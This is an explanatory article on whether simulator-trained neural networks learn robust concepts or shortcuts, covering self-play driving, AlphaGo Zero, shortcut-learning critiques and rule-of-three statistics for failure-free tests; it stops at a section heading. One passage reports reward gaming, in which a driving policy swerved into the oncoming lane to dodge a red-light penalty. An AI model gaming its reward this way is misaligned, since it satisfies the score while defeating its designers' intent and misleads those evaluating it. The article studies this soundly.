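# Brute-force training on simulated events: do neural networks learn robust concepts or shortcuts?

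## How training by repeated exposure works, and what a shortcut is

Training by repeated exposure is the standard way to make a computer perform a task that nobody knows how to program by hand. The learner is usually a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output. Engineers start with random weights, let the network attempt the task, score the attempt and adjust the weights slightly to improve the score. They repeat this millions or billions of times. When real mistakes would be slow, expensive or dangerous, most attempts take place in a simulator, a program that generates artificial events. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps what the system observes to what it does.

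Training by repeated exposure has produced programs that play Go at a superhuman level, and companies use it to develop driverless cars. Critics call it brute force and complain that the designers don't know what the resulting policy is based on. They also say the policy often relies on a shortcut, a rule that passes every test resembling the training but fails on cases that differ from it.

### The training loop

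A driving project from the University of Tartu includes all the parts of the training loop on a small scale. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies to drive in the Estonian city of Tartu without recordings of human drivers.

Each round begins with an event. The simulator picks a patch of the city map 200 metres square and puts 32 vehicles in it, along with parked cars and pedestrians who follow fixed paths. It either switches the traffic lights off or lets them change at random times. The training distribution is the set of all scenes that can come up, together with how often each occurs.

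The network then receives a list of numbers ten times per simulated second: the positions and speeds of nearby objects, the nearest pieces of road, the vehicle's own speed, and the next waypoint on its route. Each time, it returns a steering angle and an acceleration. The same network drives all the moving vehicles at once, an arrangement known as self-play.

A vehicle earns a reward of 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint. It loses points for hitting another vehicle, hitting the road border or crossing a stop line on a red light. Smaller reward terms encourage it to keep to its lane and drive smoothly. The researchers varied the size of the penalties from one vehicle to the next so that the traffic would contain both careful and reckless drivers.

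Finally the weights change, by a procedure called gradient descent. For every weight, the computer calculates how the score would move if that weight rose a little while all the others stayed put. The full list of these sensitivities is the gradient. Writing θ for the weights and L for the loss (a score on which lower is better), one update is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L is the gradient and η is a small step size. When the task supplies a reward in place of a correct answer, as in driving, the update makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less so. The next event follows, and the cycle repeats.

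Go gives a compact example of a loss written out in full. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind that started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Its loss for one board position is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's forecast of that result, so the first term penalises bad forecasts. The vector p holds the network's immediate move probabilities, and π holds the probabilities from a lookahead search guided by the network. The second term is smallest when p matches π. The last term keeps the weights small, which discourages memorising. Because the search usually picks stronger moves than the network's first guess, training the network to match the search tends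 to improve it, and a better network makes the next search stronger. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the gain in each round as small.

In the simplest account, the cycle runs until failures on a test fall below some threshold, but actual projects are less tidy. Sisask and colleagues trained each policy for eight to ten days on one graphics processor, and AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted about three days. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes an OpenAI project that used performance thresholds to adjust the difficulty of training. When the policy did well at the edge of the current range of, say, friction, the program widened that range, and when it did badly, the program narrowed it. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a threshold for release, which is closer to the simple account. A second AI model, the Critic,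 flags poor driving by the company's robotaxis. Waymo then trains on better alternatives, tests the fix in simulation, and releases the new version only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

### What people specify, and what nobody specifies

People make many of the decisions in this loop. Sisask and colleagues chose the map, traffic density, inputs, reward terms and length of training. The designers of OpenAI Five, a program that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019, went further. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team built the reward function once, at the start, from members' own familiarity with the game, and that hand-written scripts decided the order in which the characters bought items.

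People no longer even have to write the simulated events. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Waymo can now generate rare scenes, such as tornadoes and wandering elephants, with a world model. This is a network that has learned from video and other sensor data to predict what happens next. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, objected that this amounts to "AI talking to AI" and asked where the ground truth was.

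Because the policy is learned rather than written by hand, Sisask and colleagues had to watch it drive to find out what it did. It behaved sensibly in 128 constructed scenes where a vehicle started in the wrong lane for its turn, changing lanes in time in all but one, although the reward has no term for turning lanes. In 63 scenes, two vehicles approached a junction or roundabout on course to collide, one of them on a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but oddly, in 59 per cent of the scenes the vehicle on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one scene. The policy had evidently learned some way of negotiating junctions, but the tests gave no sign that it used the stop lines, and the reward did not penalise crossing them.

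The reward did include a penalty for running red lights, but the policy could avoid it because the simulator drew each red stop line across the entering lane only. On a standard set of driving tests, the policy sometimes swung into the oncoming lane and went around the line, which incurred no penalty. These manoeuvres made up about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others occurred because the test suite and the training simulator counted a violation at different moments. Researchers call the oncoming-lane manoeuvre reward gaming, which means scoring well in a way that the scoring rules allow but their designer did not intend.

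### How far the name "brute force" fits

The term "brute force" fits the amount of exposure. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three-day run in 2017, and a larger version played 29 million in about 40 days. OpenAI (2019) put OpenAI Five's experience at about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months. The robot hand's policy had accumulated roughly 13,000 simulated years by 2019. Simulation has since become much more efficient. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained driving policies on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Their simulator produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Waymo refers to tens of billions of simulated miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

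The name "brute-force training" is inaccurate, because in computer science brute-force search means trying every candidate and keeping the best. *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, by Cotra, illustrates this with noughts and crosses, where one could list every possible strategy, play them all against each other, and see which wins most often. This is impossible for a neural network because there are too many candidates. The better of the two Tartu policies has 638,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards, but even if each weight could take only two values, the number of candidates would have more than 190,000 digits. Gradient descent tries almost none of them. It keeps one candidate and repeatedly adjusts it slightly in the direction that improves its score on the latest batch of events. AlphaGo Zero's first run made 700,000 such updates. Quanta Magazine (2017) remarked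 that one would have expected a blind search through Go's possibilities to last forever, and credited the program's speed to the feedback between network and search.

An exhaustive search would find the best-scoring rule in the whole space. Gradient descent returns whichever rule it reaches by small steps from a random start, and a different rule with the same score may exist elsewhere in the space.

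### Stars and moons

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, stars were in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the top left or bottom right, so either shape or position was enough to identify the category. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and category. It had learned to use the objects' position and not their shape.

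At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars), or by location. A person would call shape the core feature, the property the task is about, and the other two spurious cues, properties that merely accompanied it in training. But nothing in the training pictures marks that difference. If two rules f and g give the same answers on every picture that the training distribution D can produce, their average losses are equal, L_D(f) = L_D(g). Drawing more pictures from D, such as a million more stars in the same two corners, would not change this.

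So the kind of test matters more than its size. A same-distribution test uses fresh events from the same mix as the training events (the literature calls it i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). An out-of-distribution test uses events that differ from the training events in some systematic way. Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in nested sets according to which of these tests they pass. The widest set holds all possible rules, including useless ones. Inside it lie the rules that solve the training data, then those that also pass a same-distribution test. The innermost set holds the intended solution, which goes on working when the distribution changes. A shortcut is a rule that gets as far as the same-distribution test and no further. For the toy task the sorting comes out like this:

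| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same arrangement | Objects moved | Objects resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Look up the memorised training picture | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by location | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Count white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

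An out-of-distribution test rules out only the shortcuts whose cue it breaks. The last two columns show that moving the objects exposes the location rule but not the pixel-counting rule, and resizing them exposes only the pixel-counting rule.

Which of the tied rules a network learns depends on its architecture as well as the data. Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights. A convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole image, could not have learned the location shortcut. Researchers have studied, both in theory and in experiments, why training settles on one rule over another.

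Geirhos and colleagues treat both shortcuts and reward gaming as shortcut learning, but the two need different fixes. The Tartu policy that dodged red lights exploited a flaw in the score, and a better penalty would remove the incentive. In the stars-and-moons task, the score rewarded exactly the right labels, but the events never separated position from shape.

### What would count as a robust concept

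The opposite of a shortcut is a robust concept. A network has a robust concept of a property if its behaviour survives changes to the incidental cues that accompanied the property in training, and if a variable inside the network tracks the property and drives that behaviour.

The first condition alone is too weak, because testers can only vary the cues they think of. Geirhos and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their ability disappeared only when the experimenters controlled for odour. Varying the lighting or the shape of the maze would not have revealed this.

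Looking inside the network is also not enough by itself, because a network can represent information without using it. The Tartu policy received the position of every stop line as an input, but hiding those inputs left its yielding the same in 62 of 63 scenes. Anyone who had found stop lines represented in the network and concluded that they made it yield would have been wrong. Testing whether an internal variable "drives" the behaviour, as the second condition requires, therefore means changing that variable, leaving the rest alone, and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it.

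### Three claims inside the critique

The complaint about brute force bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

One criticism is that the method is wasteful, which can only be judged against some other way of reaching the same performance. OpenAI conceded in 2019 that its results came "at the cost of massive amounts of experience", which can be impractical outside a game or simulator. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, likewise lists the need for large amounts of data, brittleness and dependence on accurate simulators among the method's practical weaknesses. In Rawat's own simulations, dynamic programming, which computes the best action exactly from known rules, generally matches or beats learning by trial wherever the problem is small enough for it. It is not feasible for large problems. Rawat also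 points out that a researcher who owns a simulator can produce millions of trial runs at negligible extra cost, so even a very wasteful use of experience may waste little money. In Go, the exposure clearly helped. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on expert human games, and although it predicted human moves better, the self-taught player overtook it within a day. In Tartu, extra exposure helped much less. One policy went through 630 simulated years and the other through 57, and on one standard set of routes their driving scores were 30 and 29 out of 100. The two had different architectures, so the comparison is loose, but it counts against treating years of exposure as a measure of skill.

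Another claim is that passing tests does not reveal what a system has learned. The stars and moons example shows this for same-distribution tests, since three different rules get the same marks. The same problem arose at full scale in the robot-hand project, whose camera system had to estimate how the cube was turned. In simulation, a version trained on images that all had the same look was off by 3.95 degrees on average, while a version trained on randomly varied lighting, colours and camera positions was off by 6.52. On real images, the first was off by 128.83 degrees and the second by 7.81, so anyone choosing by the simulated test would have picked the version that failed on real images. The claim leaves open how much a cleverer test can reveal. Berner and colleagues opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days to find out whether inventive opponents could exploit it. It won 99.4 per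 cent of 7,257 games, counting abandoned games as wins, but 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times. Waymo accepts that a driving system's reasons can be hidden. It warns of "black box failures" in systems that go straight from camera pixels to steering commands, and it has a separate program check every proposed path.

The remaining claim is that networks often learn shortcuts. Some philosophers hold that learning by exposure could never yield anything better, but critics usually make a claim about frequency, which a logical argument cannot establish. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result equally well. This is sound advice about the burden of proof, but it does not establish how often the shortcut is the true explanation, and they add that networks can acquire high-level abilities. Collections of failures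 do not establish the frequency either. Geirhos and colleagues say that a good out-of-distribution test should, among other things, be one that most current models struggle with. This makes sense for finding weaknesses, but tests chosen because models fail them will overstate how often models fail. A fair estimate of how often networks learn shortcuts needs tests fixed before the results are seen, on networks that were not selected because they had failed.

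## The case against learning by exposure, and the replies

The best-known arguments against learning by exposure date from 2016 to 2019. They are based mostly on principle, with a few experiments as illustrations. They help explain what kind of failure to expect, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

### Seeing and doing

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, equates deep learning with textbook curve fitting. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions about the world into three levels. The lowest is association, written P(y|x), which is how probable y is if we see x. For example, a shop's records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The second is intervention, written P(y|do(x)), which is how probable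 y is if we make x happen, for instance by doubling a price. The highest is counterfactuals, such as what Joe would earn now if he had finished college, given that he left after two years. Pearl claims that data from one level cannot answer questions from a higher one, however much data there is.

An invented example shows why. A shop has the same number of visitors every day and a busy season that fills half the year. It charges a high price on 90 per cent of busy-season days and on 10 per cent of the others. Visitors buy at these rates:

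| | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| Busy season | 60% | 80% |
| Quiet season | 10% | 30% |

In both seasons the high price puts people off. But nine in ten high-price days fall in the busy season, so over the whole year 55 per cent of visitors buy on high-price days and only 35 per cent on low-price days. A network that predicted sales from price alone would learn this pattern and pass every same-distribution test, and an owner who raised prices on the strength of it would lose sales. To get the effect of setting the price, one has to average over the seasons according to how common they are:

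P(buy | do(price)) = Σ P(buy | price, season) · P(season)

where the sum runs over the two seasons. This gives 35 per cent for the high price and 55 for the low one, the reverse of the raw records. The formula is only right if the season influences both price and sales and nothing else does. Pearl points out that the data cannot confirm or refute an assumption of this kind, so it has to come from knowledge of how the shop works.

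This argument is strong against learners that only watch, but weaker against policies trained in a simulator, because they act. *ML beyond Curve Fitting*, a tutorial on Pearl's methods, calls the curve-fitting remark an overstatement that ignores reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards. Pearl writes that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that AI planners learn them by using the actions available to them. The Tartu driving policies chose their own steering and received a score for what followed, which puts their experience on Pearl's second level.

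But they learned only what steering does in the simulator. Pearl also argues that a machine trained in one environment can't be expected to do well in another unless someone has identified what changed, and that identifying it requires a causal model. This is the part of the argument that still applies to simulator-trained policies.

### Rules and concepts

Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, based a similar complaint on experiments. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, applied the phrase "brute force approach" to an image classifier with 60 million adjustable parameters and about a million training pictures. His simplest evidence came from 1997, when he trained small networks to return whatever number they received. The numbers were in binary, with one input unit and one output unit per digit, and the training examples were all even. The networks handled the even numbers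 they had seen and some they had not, but they failed on every odd number, returning 14 for 15, for example.

The last input unit was off throughout training because every even number ends in 0 in binary. Gradient descent changes a connection in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from, so the connections from that unit never changed, while the last output unit learned to stay off. Adding units or layers did not help, and neither did first training the network on odd numbers in a different context.

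"Return the number" and "return the number with its last digit set to 0" fit the even numbers equally well, so the networks' answers were consistent with their training data. People choose the first rule anyway. Marcus concludes that networks need something besides examples, and he grants that a network's design can sometimes supply it. A convolutional network, for instance, recognises a shifted object because its builders designed it to do so.

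Marcus's second example was the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Commentators said that DeepMind's system had worked out that it should dig a tunnel through the wall. But a more efficient successor to that system failed when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle to a different height or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus inferred that the system had no robust concept of a wall. The researchers' choice of tests calls for some caution because they were promoting a rival method, though moving the paddle is not an unusual change.

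Other limits Marcus listed have not held up well. He placed common-sense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, essentially outside the scope of deep learning, and AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics. The argument about odd numbers does not depend on those other limits.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, define a concept more precisely, as a model of a class that supports several uses. A person who sees one example of an unfamiliar written character can recognise it in other handwriting, which is all a classifier has to do, but can also draw a new version, break it into strokes and invent further characters in the same style. Lake and colleagues think people build such models quickly because they combine familiar parts, look for causes, and start with basic expectations about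 objects and other minds.

Their main example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's DQN system practised for 924 hours of game time and scored less than 10 per cent of what a professional player scored with about two hours' practice. Later versions reached 83 and 96 per cent, but one of these was below 3.5 per cent after its first two hours, compared with about 1.5 per cent for random play. Two of the authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and matched the professional's average within 20 minutes.

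Lake and colleagues then list goals that a person could adopt immediately, such as getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend by a little, or touching every floe exactly once. They predict that DQN would need retraining for a new goal, and that even recolouring the objects would ruin its play.

One of their reviewers objected that the comparison was unfair, since people come to Frostbite after years of experience with objects and games and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their point. But if prior experience is what makes people fast, the problem is training from scratch on a single task, and wider exposure might be part of the solution. They allow for this, writing that networks could acquire the missing structure from earlier experience with related tasks.

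### Buying skill with data

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to how the field measures progress. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he describes a hypothetical program that stores situations in a table together with good actions. When it faces a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and repeats the action stored there. With enough entries, it could play any video game well, because a game can generate unlimited data. But a larger table would not make it any better at handling unfamiliar situations. The program's skill comes from the data its designers supplied, just as an old chess machine's skill came from the knowledge its programmers wrote into it.

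Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. In symbols,

I = Avg [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

The average runs over tasks. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and ω is the value we place on doing so. The sum runs over the possible training histories C that bring the system up to that level, each weighted by its probability p(C). The remaining three quantities rest on H(s), the length of the shortest computer program that produces s:

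- GD, generalisation difficulty, is the fraction of the solution that someone would still have to write after being given the shortest program that is perfect on the training examples.
- P, for priors, is the fraction of the solution already contained in the system before training.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, added up step by step and divided by the length of the solution.

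A system scores higher if it starts with less prior knowledge and needs less experience. A task whose test repeats the training has a generalization difficulty of zero, so it adds nothing to the system's total score, however well the system performs.

One of Chollet's examples shows why GD need not be zero even when the training rule looks sensible. Suppose a learner knows that the point −0.75 is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero". This rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stored both old points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. The shortest rule that fits the past can therefore discard information that is useful later. The example fits poorly with Chollet's criticism of lookup tables, since the program that succeeds is a small lookup table.

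No general method can compute H, so nobody can calculate a real system's score. As a practical substitute, Chollet offered the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles. The solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. According to *PotARCin* (2026), reasoning models have now nearly saturated the first version, which prompted Chollet and others to release harder successors. High scores on ARC are open to the same doubt as high scores on Go. *PotARCin* returns to the original puzzles to examine whether a rule that a model has inferred also works in closely related uses.

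*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether intelligence is only that. Chollet, however, offers his definition of intelligence as efficient learning only as one useful definition among many, and he agrees that measuring skill is entirely appropriate when people only want the specified task done.

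Chollet's argument also leaves open whether skill gained through massive training is shallow. A policy that needed a thousand times more practice than a person may still have learned the right rule. Chollet therefore needs examples to show that such systems are brittle, and he cites OpenAI Five, which ordinary players learned to beat reliably within days of its public release. Yet it won over 99 per cent of those public games. His other observation, that OpenAI Five could play only a restricted version of Dota 2 with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, is harder to answer.

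### The case for more exposure

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, draws the opposite conclusion from the same history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers have repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, made short-term gains, and then lost to general methods that use more computation. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game complained that brute force "was not how people played chess". Go followed the same course twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that designers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

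Sutton's argument has held up well as a forecast of which methods win. But he judges methods by their performance, and the critics are asking what that performance depends on. Chollet also discusses the 1997 chess match and says it taught researchers little beyond how to build a chess machine, so he and Sutton can both be right. Sutton's account of computer vision includes an exception to his argument. Modern networks have discarded most hand-built ideas but kept convolution and certain invariances, which are the kind of built-in structure that Marcus wants more of.

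Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, go further and argue that brains also work by brute-force fitting. Their argument depends on the difference between interpolation, predicting cases that lie between known examples, and extrapolation, predicting cases beyond them. If a set of points follows the parabola y = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x², anyone who finds the three θs can predict y for any x. A flexible network fitted to the same points will predict well inside their range but badly outside it. Scientists prefer the formula, but outside a laboratory it may stop holding at the edge of the data, and then extrapolating from it fails too. The alternative is to sample so widely that nearly every case one will ever meet lies between known examples.

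Hasson and colleagues illustrate this with FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people. Its trainers didn't specify which facial features matter, and it generalised to a million pictures of people who weren't in the training set. Hasson and colleagues add that the network would do worse on East Asian faces if its trainers had left them out, much as people tend to be worse at telling apart faces of other races.

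The evidence for brains is thinner. Hasson and colleagues note that a cubic millimetre of cortex has about 300 million adjustable connections, which would make it very flexible at fitting data, and compare learning with evolution, which also finds solutions without understanding them. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* supports them with simulations suggesting that direct fitting is a viable way to learn to see, though chicks and people may not learn that way. Hasson and colleagues estimate that a person knows roughly 5,000 faces and predict that FaceNet would become more human-like if trained on that many. They also accept that current networks fall short on some high-level tasks.

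### Where interpolation runs out

FaceNet reduces each picture to 128 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, and 200 million pictures would cover almost none of them. So the network can't be filling in small gaps between neighbouring examples. It works because it has learned a measure of similarity, unlike Chollet's lookup table, which uses a fixed one. Under the learned measure, two pictures of the same person are close together even if the lighting and angle differ.

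This matters for shortcuts because that learned measure determines whether a new case lies "between" the old ones. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach. A network that compares pictures partly by their background will place a cow on a beach far from every cow in the training set, while a system that compared animals by shape would place it close to them. Dense sampling helps only if it includes cows in many places, so that the background no longer reliably indicates a cow.

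Interpolation therefore works best where the rules stay the same and the trainers can generate or collect every kind of case. Go meets both conditions, and speech recognition largely does too. Marcus concedes that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any other method.

Learning by exposure works badly when the world changes. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches, did well at first and then missed the peak of the 2013 season. Learning by exposure also works badly for events missing from the training data. A simulator can make a rare event common, a major advantage over recorded data, but only if a person or a learned model specifies that event. An event that the simulator cannot produce has a frequency of zero in training, like the odd numbers in Marcus's experiment.

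### The horse, the rats and the tank

Of the three stories that recur in discussions of shortcuts, the best documented is that of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to understand spoken questions and do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the horse and published the results in 1907. Hans was responding to slight, unintended signals from the questioner and could not answer without seeing the person's face, according to the summary in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024).

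The story of the rats that seemed to see colours but were smelling the paint is less well sourced. Geirhos and colleagues cite no published source, only a conversation that one of them had with the researcher Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which Rawlins confirmed by email in 2019. The story is plausible and comes from a named scientist, but nobody can check the procedure or the numbers.

The third story, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, is probably untrue. In the story, the network learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones because the photographers had taken the pictures with tanks in different weather from those without. The writer Gwern Branwen traced the versions of the story, which differ in their details, and concluded that the experiment probably never happened. The story illustrates what a shortcut is, but it should not count as evidence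 that networks use shortcuts.

Psychologists interpret cases like Hans using a rule called Morgan's Canon. In 1903 Lloyd Morgan advised them never to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. Geirhos and colleagues adapted the rule to networks, advising researchers not to attribute a result to a high-level ability if it can be "adequately explained by shortcut learning".

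The word "adequately" is important because a sceptic can nearly always imagine some shortcut behind a success. The rule is useful only when the sceptic names a cue and tests it, as Pfungst did by taking the questioner out of the horse's sight. Geirhos and colleagues suggest a related test for machines, in which researchers give the task to a system that cannot have the intended ability. For example, researchers have found that a model can answer some questions about a film without being shown it. Anyone crediting another model with understanding films should first discount the questions that this model can answer.

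### Fair comparisons

The Canon is a rule against giving machines too much credit. The philosopher Cameron Buckner warns of the opposite error, judging animals or machines against an inflated picture of what humans can do, which he calls anthropofabulation. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* he complains that critics are sceptical of the machine's performance but accept the human standard without checking it.

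Lake and colleagues faulted DQN because it could not switch from seeking the highest score to seeking the lowest. People switch goals more easily in Frostbite, but evidently not in every task. Chollet points out that people are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but that their performance drops below that of a very simple mechanical rule when they have to find the longest route instead. A fair comparison would measure how well both people and networks switch goals.

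Another reply is that a system may have the relevant knowledge and still fail because of some superficial limit on its ability to show it. Firestone makes this argument in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), using a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. For instance, Geirhos and colleagues report that standard networks label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence. A person would not make that mistake, but a person can also answer "a pattern that looks a bit like a guitar", while a classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels. Firestone proposes equalising such constraints before comparing humans with machines.

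The distinction between competence and performance could easily become an excuse, since one can blame any failure on performance. It needs the same discipline as Morgan's Canon. Anyone who blames a performance constraint should name it, remove it, and see whether the failure goes away. Marcus's networks would not pass this test, because they had an output unit for the last digit and nothing prevented them from switching it on.

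### Who decides what is a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Steinmann and colleagues make this explicit in a formal definition. They mark some of the features a model receives as relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between any other feature and the answer is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it relies on one. Whoever sets the task decides which features are relevant. In their example, a network that has to sort pictures into land birds and water birds goes by the background. The background is spurious if the aim is to identify the kind of bird, but relevant if the aim is to identify the habitat, in which case the bird's shape is spurious.

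Once someone has set the aim, whether a rule keeps working when the background changes is a matter of fact, not opinion. Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from ones that data collectors introduced. Water birds really do spend more time near water, so a rule based on background will often be right outdoors. If every water bird picture in the data set carries a photographer's signature, a rule based on the signature is also a shortcut, but a much more fragile one, because it will be useless on anyone else's pictures.

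Ilyas and colleagues (2019) complicated this account by studying adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. Many researchers had regarded them as glitches. Ilyas and colleagues imperceptibly altered pictures of one thing, such as a dog, until a trained network classified them as something else, such as a cat. They gave each altered picture the network's wrong answer as its label and trained a new network on a data set of these pictures. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The invisible changes must have carried patterns that really do go with those labels.

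Geirhos and colleagues treat adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning. That is fair if the aim is to see as people see, because a change that leaves the cat looking exactly the same should not alter the answer. But a network that uses these patterns has learned something true about photographs of cats, even though people have no word for it, whereas a network that reads signatures relies on an accident of one data set.

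Such a pattern is still not a robust concept of a cat, since anyone who can edit the pixels can change the pattern without changing the animal shown. It is even further from what Lake and colleagues mean by a concept, which would let the network draw a cat or name its parts. But the finding does weaken the common inference that a network has learned nothing real when its internal variables match no human idea, since that mismatch alone is no evidence for the conclusion.

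## What it proves when failures stop: the statistics

Critics and defenders of learning by exposure agree that enough training can nearly eliminate a policy's failures in a simulator. We can calculate exactly how much a test with no failures proves, as long as the test events come from the same mix as the events the policy will meet in use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a policy fails on a fraction p of all events, and testers draw n events at random, each independent of the others. The chance that the policy passes every one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean test would be a surprising piece of luck, so a clean test counts against large values of p. By the usual convention, testers reject any value that would give a clean test less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

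(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when many were reporting no complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death cannot rule out a death rate of 1 in 100.

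After one million simulated events without a failure, a policy may still fail up to three times per million events. If a fleet of vehicles meets ten million such events a day, that upper bound allows 30 failures a day. The true number may well be zero, since the bound is only the highest failure rate that the test hasn't ruled out. Making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many events without a failure.

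The 95 per cent confidence level means that a policy with a failure rate above the bound would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular policy is safe, which also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

The rule requires independent events, but driving decisions are rarely independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call the assumption "only approximate, at best", because one decision leads into the next. A car that decides ten times a second makes 10,000 decisions in about 17 minutes, so a million decisions may come from only 100 drives. If failures depend mostly on the road and weather of a given drive, n is closer to 100 than to a million. Salako and Muhammad also show that logging only "failure", without recording whether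 a safety monitor braked needlessly or missed a danger, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use the log cautiously.

### The bound holds only for the mix that was tested

Suppose one kind of event, such as a horse-drawn cart at night, makes up 1 in 10 million simulated events but 1 in 100,000 real ones. The policy always fails on it and never fails on anything else. The chance that a million simulated events include no such cart is

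(1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90

so the policy passes the test about 90 per cent of the time, and the testers report at most three failures per million. On real roads it fails ten times per million, more than three times the "proven" bound. The fleet in the earlier example would have 100 failures a day.

The testers calculated the bound correctly, and it holds in the simulator, where the policy fails only once in 10 million events. Their mistake was applying it to the world, where the mix of events is different. If no kind of event is more than W times as common in the world as in the simulator, the real failure rate is at most W times the simulated one, and the bound becomes 3W/n. In the cart example W is 100, so the bound is 300 failures per million, which is correct but useless. If the simulator cannot produce some kind of event that happens in the world, W is infinite and there is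 no bound.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, likewise required that test cases for ordinary software statistically represent the inputs met in use. They added that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of an environment well enough to apply a reliability figure from one environment to another. An environment can change even if nothing new appears in it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a car in one city that meets rain, darkness and glare in different proportions in winter and summer.

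### How far a car would have to drive

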